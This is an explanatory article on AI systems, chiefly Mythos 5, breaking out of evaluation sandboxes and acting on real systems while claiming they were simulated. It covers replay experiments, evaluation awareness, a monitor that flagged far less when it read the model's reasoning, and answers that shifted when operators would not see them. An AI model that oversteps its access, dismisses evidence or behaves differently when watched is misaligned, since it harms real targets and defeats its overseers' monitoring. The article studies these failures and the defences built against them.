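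To test for bias, Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. But the model's reasons for dismissing the evidence were poor. It took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged them. When outside systems installed its package, it called them scripted actors. No evidence can raise p if the model treats every sign of a real system as a sign of a very good simulation.

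In a more direct test, Anthropic went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added clearer signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told outright that the connection led to the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

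Proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. It stopped entirely when the operator explicitly prohibited access.

The timing of the reminder also mattered. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. Zhang's time-travel games gave a similar result.

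These percentages are rough because the replays start in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, and language models graded most of the answers. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are more reliable than any single figure.

### How Anthropic's account changed

The July report said that Claude believed it was in a simulation. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and faults in the models, and said that the false statement about internet access may have contributed. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

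Anthropic also had to revise the cautious optimism in the July report, where the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop by itself. When Anthropic replayed that run from the point where the model recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Anthropic found a likely contributor to Mythos 5's behavior, though not a single cause. An earlier version of the model had trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company dropped these tasks from the final version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake.

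The two explanations are compatible. Either a sealed environment or models that stopped when they met real systems would have prevented all four incidents. But the safeguards did not fail independently, because the testers put their false belief about the environment into the prompt, which weakened the models' judgment too. The same belief could also have weakened a third safeguard, monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which uses a language model to look for reckless behavior, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept saying that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't.

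Anthropic has been investigating its own models and tests, so an outside judgment would help. The company signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and employees. In late November, METR's incomplete list of updates contained no report on the incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

The opposite mistake can also happen when a model in a properly sealed sandbox suspects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) called detecting a test "evaluation awareness". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

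This kind of suspicion is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Normally, 100 test runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of them, and suspicion alone was enough to make it behave well. Then only the other four runs are evidence of how it acts when it isn't suspicious, and four clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. This is the worst case, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

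There is some evidence that a model's answers depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during the replays whether it was doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time. When Anthropic also promised that the operators wouldn't see the answer, the rate rose to 27%.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions harm no one. Anthropic built simulated versions of the security tests, in which an automated system tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

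Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In their simulations of the British case, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Their recommendation seems right, because an agent that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real will attack real targets when it is mistaken. Good behavior in a sandbox deserves less weight, since the model may behave well only because it noticed the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved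 training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It paused its security tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules, which also apply to outside partners. By default, a test now runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation.

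Occasional checks would not be enough, because companies run these tests so often. Over 141,006 runs, a fault that exposes one run in 10,000 would expose about 14. The people responsible for all the runs can't ignore that risk, even though an individual agent could reasonably do so at the start of its run.

Partners should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test. They should do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that the task can be solved, since an agent whose target is offline tends to look for another one.

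Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the claim about having no access is false, it misleads the model about everything that follows. The instruction not to use the internet remains valid even if the sandbox accidentally allows access, so a configuration mistake no longer weakens the model's restraint.

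Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape or reach the internet before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably caught this behavior in the incident transcripts, though its designers already knew what it had to catch. A review of recent internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

AISI made similar changes after its own case. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of them. For some tests, it has removed the real environment altogether. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a language model made up the result of every action,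 so the OpenAI model being tested could not affect anything real. GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But a model that notices the results are made up has good reason to think that nothing is real, which makes it harder to tell what it would do on the actual internet.
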